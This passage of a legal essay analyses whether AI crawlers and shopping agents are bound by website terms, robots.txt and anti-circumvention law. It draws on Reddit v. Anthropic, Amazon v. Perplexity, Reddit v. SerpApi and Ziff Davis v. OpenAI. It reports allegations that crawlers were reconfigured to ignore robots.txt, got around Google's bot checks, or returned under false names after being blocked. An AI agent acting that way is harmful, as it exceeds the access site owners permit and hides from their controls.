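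The fourth developer never visited the forum but downloaded a dataset that somebody else had scraped. The forum can't argue that this developer accepted its terms by visiting. A contract binds only its parties, and knowing where the posts came from doesn't make the developer a party. The forum's complaint would also be about the use of copies, which copyright covers. Its contract claim is against the scraper, who may be hard to find or have no money.

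Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that Perplexity made a similar argument in a different Reddit lawsuit, where it said Reddit cannot allege liability for merely buying scraped data. A developer that tells a scraper which pages to fetch is at greater risk than one that downloads a finished file, because the forum can argue that the scraper was the developer's agent. If the fourth developer had once opened a company account, for example to advertise, it might already have promised not to use the posts commercially. The case would then depend largely on preemption.

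The fifth developer sells an AI agent that uses websites for its customers. One customer has a forum account and asks the agent to collect every post about tomatoes. The forum has a good claim against the customer, who accepted the terms, but the claim is hardly worth bringing. Its claim against the developer is weaker because the developer did not tick the box to accept the terms. If the forum has warned the developer, it could instead allege that the developer interfered with its contract with the customer.

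### Amazon v. Perplexity and AI agents

A recent Ninth Circuit decision improves the fifth developer's position, although it concerns hacking law. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute. The suit concerned Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent, called the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for its user. In March 2026 a federal judge barred the Assistant from Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the judge thought an agent's access could be unlawful even if the user had permitted it.

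The Ninth Circuit vacated that injunction on 4 August 2026. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. The browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool.

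The Ninth Circuit limited its Amazon ruling to the two statutes and the facts before it. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as saying it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". In comments on the same post, Eric Goldman points out that, according to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access "via private terms of service for its users".

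The words "for its users" matter for contract claims because, if the user is the one visiting, a site that treats each visit as acceptance gets another agreement with the user and none with the agent's developer. The court did not decide that, and a judge in a contract case could see it differently. Goldman also suggests that a developer may become the responsible party if it helps its users enough, although nobody yet knows how much help is enough.

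Many agents work differently from Comet. If an agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer's own computers contact the site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that this design could lead to a different result. ClaudeBot differs even more from Comet, because Anthropic runs it and no user directs its visits, so the decision does little to help Anthropic.

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court on 21 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. That could reopen the question of who accessed Amazon, since the ruling rested on what those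 servers did.

A day earlier, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. In a popup, Amazon told people that an unauthorised agent's continued access "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Constantin describes both moves as relying on contract law. The popup's wording is consistent with the Ninth Circuit's footnote, because Amazon asserts that its customers agreed to the conditions, not that Meta did.

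### What a court could award

A crawler's operator that loses a contract case may owe little, because contract law offers no statutory damages and the plaintiff has to prove what the breach cost. Federal copyright law, by contrast, lets an owner who registered a work in time claim between $750 and $30,000 for it without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

Punitive damages are also usually unavailable for breach of contract. Section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows them only for breach of "an obligation not arising from contract". Reddit asked for punitive damages against Anthropic, but to win them it would have to prove a claim such as trespass or interference and show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence.

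The gardening forum could claim its server costs, but these may be tiny. If a crawler fetched a million pages and each cost the forum a hundredth of a cent to deliver, the total would be $100. The cost would be higher if the crawler forced the forum to buy extra servers, but the forum would need invoices and traffic records to show that it did.

Lost licence fees could be much larger, but they are harder to prove. Under section 3301 of the Civil Code, a plaintiff can recover contract damages only if their nature and origin are clearly ascertainable. The forum also has to show what would have happened if the developer had kept its promise. The developer might have bought a licence, or it might have trained its model on other gardening sites, in which case the forum lost no fee. The best evidence would be messages in which the two sides discussed a price. The next best would be licences that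 similar developers bought.

Reddit has those licences, but the amount they imply is very open to dispute. Google pays $60 million a year, which comes to between $51 million and $56 million over the 308 to 338 days in which Reddit counted 100,000 visits. That is probably too high, because Google's licence also covers showing Reddit's content in search results and gives access to far more than 100,000 pages.

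Anthropic would want to price only what its bots took. Reddit hosts billions of posts and comments. If, for illustration, Google's fee covers three billion of them, each costs two cents. If an average page contains fifty, a page costs $1 and 100,000 pages cost $100,000, about one five-hundredth of the first figure. A licence to use everything is worth more than its contents sold one by one, so the second estimate may be too low.

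The price Google paid in 2024 is also weaker evidence of what Reddit could have charged for posts in 2021, and prices may have risen since. Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) describes reports that Reddit had reopened negotiations with Google to get more money and traffic.

Preemption is another legal obstacle to recovering licence fees, because the fees mostly pay for the use of posts. If the forum can't enforce its ban on commercial use, it may not be able to recover the fees either, unless it can claim them as damages for improper access, as X tried to do.

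An injunction may matter more than damages. The forum could ask the court to order a developer to stop crawling and to delete the posts it took. An order to delete a trained model would be much more drastic, since the forum's posts may be a tiny part of its training data. According to Ropes & Gray, the judgment that followed hiQ and LinkedIn's settlement included a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages. The companies agreed on that figure, so it is weak evidence of what a judge would have awarded. That amount would be a minor expense for a large AI company, but a permanent ban on crawling a useful site might be a more serious loss.

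### Reddit v. SerpApi: a claim that needs no contract

Reddit has found a way to sue scrapers without proving that they agreed to its terms. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity and three scraping companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in federal court in New York. According to the complaint, the scrapers could not get past Reddit's defences, so they collected its posts from Google's search results. Reddit alleged that they opened almost three billion results pages containing its content in two weeks of July 2025.

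The main claims rely on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The measure in this case was SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping bots out of its results with CAPTCHAs and similar tests. A scraper that never saw Reddit's user agreement could still be liable for getting around SearchGuard.

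On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of these claims proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* sets out his reasoning. He rejected SerpApi and Perplexity's argument that a measure can't control access if any human visitor can see the same page, and compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a front door only for residents. He also found it plausible that Perplexity had itself circumvented SearchGuard, since it allegedly ran the searches and set their parameters. Developers that buy data from a scraper and also direct the scraping could face similar claims.

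Ownership was less of an obstacle than in an infringement suit, because the DMCA gives a claim to "any person injured" and Judge Engelmayer held that this is not limited to copyright owners. Perplexity (2026) had objected that neither Reddit nor its users had any authority over how Google ran SearchGuard. Reddit (2026) answered that a copyright holder need not help design or operate a measure to be protected by it, and the judge found it plausible that Reddit had authorised Google to protect its content. Google's own suit against SerpApi failed at a similar stage in California because Google had not alleged enough about the terms of its licences. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that a website should contractually require its licensees to protect the data.

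Judge Engelmayer dismissed some of Reddit's claims, those for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, as preempted. He reasoned that they were really about copying and that circumvention did not make them different in kind. Four months earlier, Judge Thompson had reached the opposite conclusion on the same kinds of claim against Anthropic. Anthropic can cite Engelmayer's New York ruling in San Francisco, but it does not bind the court there.

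The DMCA also provides statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each of three billion results pages counted as one act, the minimum would be $600 billion. A court is unlikely to award that much, but even a small fraction would far exceed what a contract claim could recover.

Reddit did not make a DMCA claim against Anthropic. Such a claim arises under federal law, so it would have put the case in the federal court that Reddit was trying to avoid. Reddit would also have had to show that ClaudeBot got around a real barrier. The gardening forum could not use the DMCA against a crawler that only requested public pages and received them.

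### What websites do about notice and access

Websites can try to improve their position by making their terms harder to miss or their pages harder to reach. Two older methods, log-in walls and demand letters, have the best record in court. A log-in wall makes visitors accept the terms before they see anything, and hiQ's use of fake LinkedIn accounts shows how badly a scraper can fare in court after doing so. But the wall also keeps out search engines and casual readers, which a public forum depends on. A demand letter is much less disruptive, and judges have repeatedly treated one as notice. But the site has to know whom to write to, which is difficult if a bot hides its identity.

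Robots.txt reaches crawlers that nobody has identified, because a well-behaved crawler fetches the file before anything else. But one attempt to give it legal force has failed. Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable and CNET, alleged that OpenAI's crawler GPTBot had ignored its robots.txt files, and argued that this was circumvention under the DMCA. Judge Sidney Stein rejected the claim in December 2025. In the opinion, which Goldman quotes in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding*, the judge compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn.

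Ziff Davis then tried to add allegations that OpenAI had encouraged websites to use robots.txt against GPTBot, found that obeying the file hindered its work, and reconfigured the bot to ignore it. Stein (2025) refused to allow them on 18 December in *Opinion & Order* because, even with them, the file would stop only crawlers whose makers had chosen to obey it.

Goldman notes that this leaves unsettled what legal effect robots.txt has outside the DMCA. Comparing robots.txt to a sign on the grass is less damaging to a contract claim, because someone who has read a sign knows what it says. But an ordinary robots.txt file still offers no terms to accept.

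Some newer schemes are meant to fill that gap. In September 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, introduced "content signals". A site adds a line to robots.txt stating whether crawlers may use its pages for search, AI-generated answers, and AI training. A comment in the file explains the signals and states that anyone accessing the site agrees to follow them. Really Simple Licensing, which appeared the same month with Reddit among its first supporters, adds a link from robots.txt to a machine-readable licence that may set a price.

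No court appears to have decided whether either scheme binds a crawler's operator. Both would give the gardening forum a better argument than its footer link does. Cloudflare's comment contains the kind of explicit statement that Reddit's pages lack. The crawler fetches the file containing it on every visit, much as Register.com sent its notice with every answer. The operator could reply that crawlers skip comments and that no employee read this one, but that would be less convincing if the company had programmed its crawler to recognise the signals.

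A crawler that reads robots.txt may give its operator notice of the terms in it. If courts enforced those terms only against operators whose crawlers fetched the file, they would reward operators for ignoring it.

AI companies' public statements may reduce that problem. Anthropic tells website owners that its bots follow robots.txt and do not try to bypass CAPTCHAs. OpenAI and Perplexity have made similar statements about robots.txt for crawlers that run without a user's request. By the end of 2025, though, Perplexity said in its documentation that it generally ignored the file when a user had asked for a page, and OpenAI warned in its own documentation that the rules might not apply to such requests. Because these statements are not promises to any particular website, a site may have a better claim for deception than for breach of contract if one is false.

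As long as a block works, the site doesn't need to settle whether the crawler's operator agreed to its terms. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Amazon added restrictions on bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to its robots.txt file in August 2025. Those restrictions are only requests, whereas the block on Muse a year later interrupted Muse's users. A block also provides evidence that the operator knew its crawler was unwelcome. An operator that sends a blocked crawler back under a false name can hardly deny knowing this, and it may now face a DMCA claim as well. The *SerpApi* ruling is the best support for such a claim so far, but it came before either side had presented evidence, and Whitford (2026), in *Reddit's US claims against Perplexity AI, scraper survive under DMCA reading*, calls the judge's interpretation broad.

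### Should websites be able to keep crawlers out?

People who post on a public forum have reasons to want the site to control who copies their posts, including wanting deleted posts to stay deleted. According to Loeb & Loeb, Judge Engelmayer found that Reddit's deletion feature encourages people to speak candidly about subjects such as mental health, fertility and trauma, and that getting around it could harm Reddit's reputation. Websites also pay for the servers that crawlers use. In his comments on the Amazon ruling, Goldman asks why the law should not support a site owner who has clearly said what they do not want.

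He also gives the main counterargument, that if websites can impose terms on anyone who opens a page, ordinary people risk legal trouble whenever they fail to check whether they may visit. Reporters and researchers have more to lose, because they often collect data that a company would prefer them not to have. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warn that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would deter such work. A broad contract rule could also deter it. Techdirt argues that Reddit's DMCA theory would also threaten search engines and archives, which depend on copying other people's pages.

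Licensing favours rich companies like Google, which can afford Reddit's price, over university laboratories and new search engines that can't. Julien Khaleghy, the head of SerpApi, objected in a statement (SerpApi, 2026) that Reddit wants to make money from what millions of people posted freely. SerpApi has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is right that users created the posts. Amazon's motives are mixed too. It was testing a feature that buys products from other websites while it was objecting to other companies' shopping agents.

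California's notice rule is a reasonable compromise between these interests. A site that objects to a particular crawler can send its operator a letter, and a search engine or researcher who hasn't received one can continue without studying the terms of every page. But a platform can also send a letter to a researcher who is investigating it, and a small research group may stop even if the platform would lose in court. Judges could reduce that danger by enforcing limits on traffic more readily than restrictions on who may read or copy public pages.

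Contract law gives limited protection to people who delete their posts. A site's terms bind only those who agreed to them, so they may not cover a developer that downloaded a gardening forum's posts from someone else. The forum also decides whether to sue, and it may care more about licence fees than about one member's regretted post. A statute requiring AI developers to delete posts when their authors do would protect that member however the developer obtained the posts.
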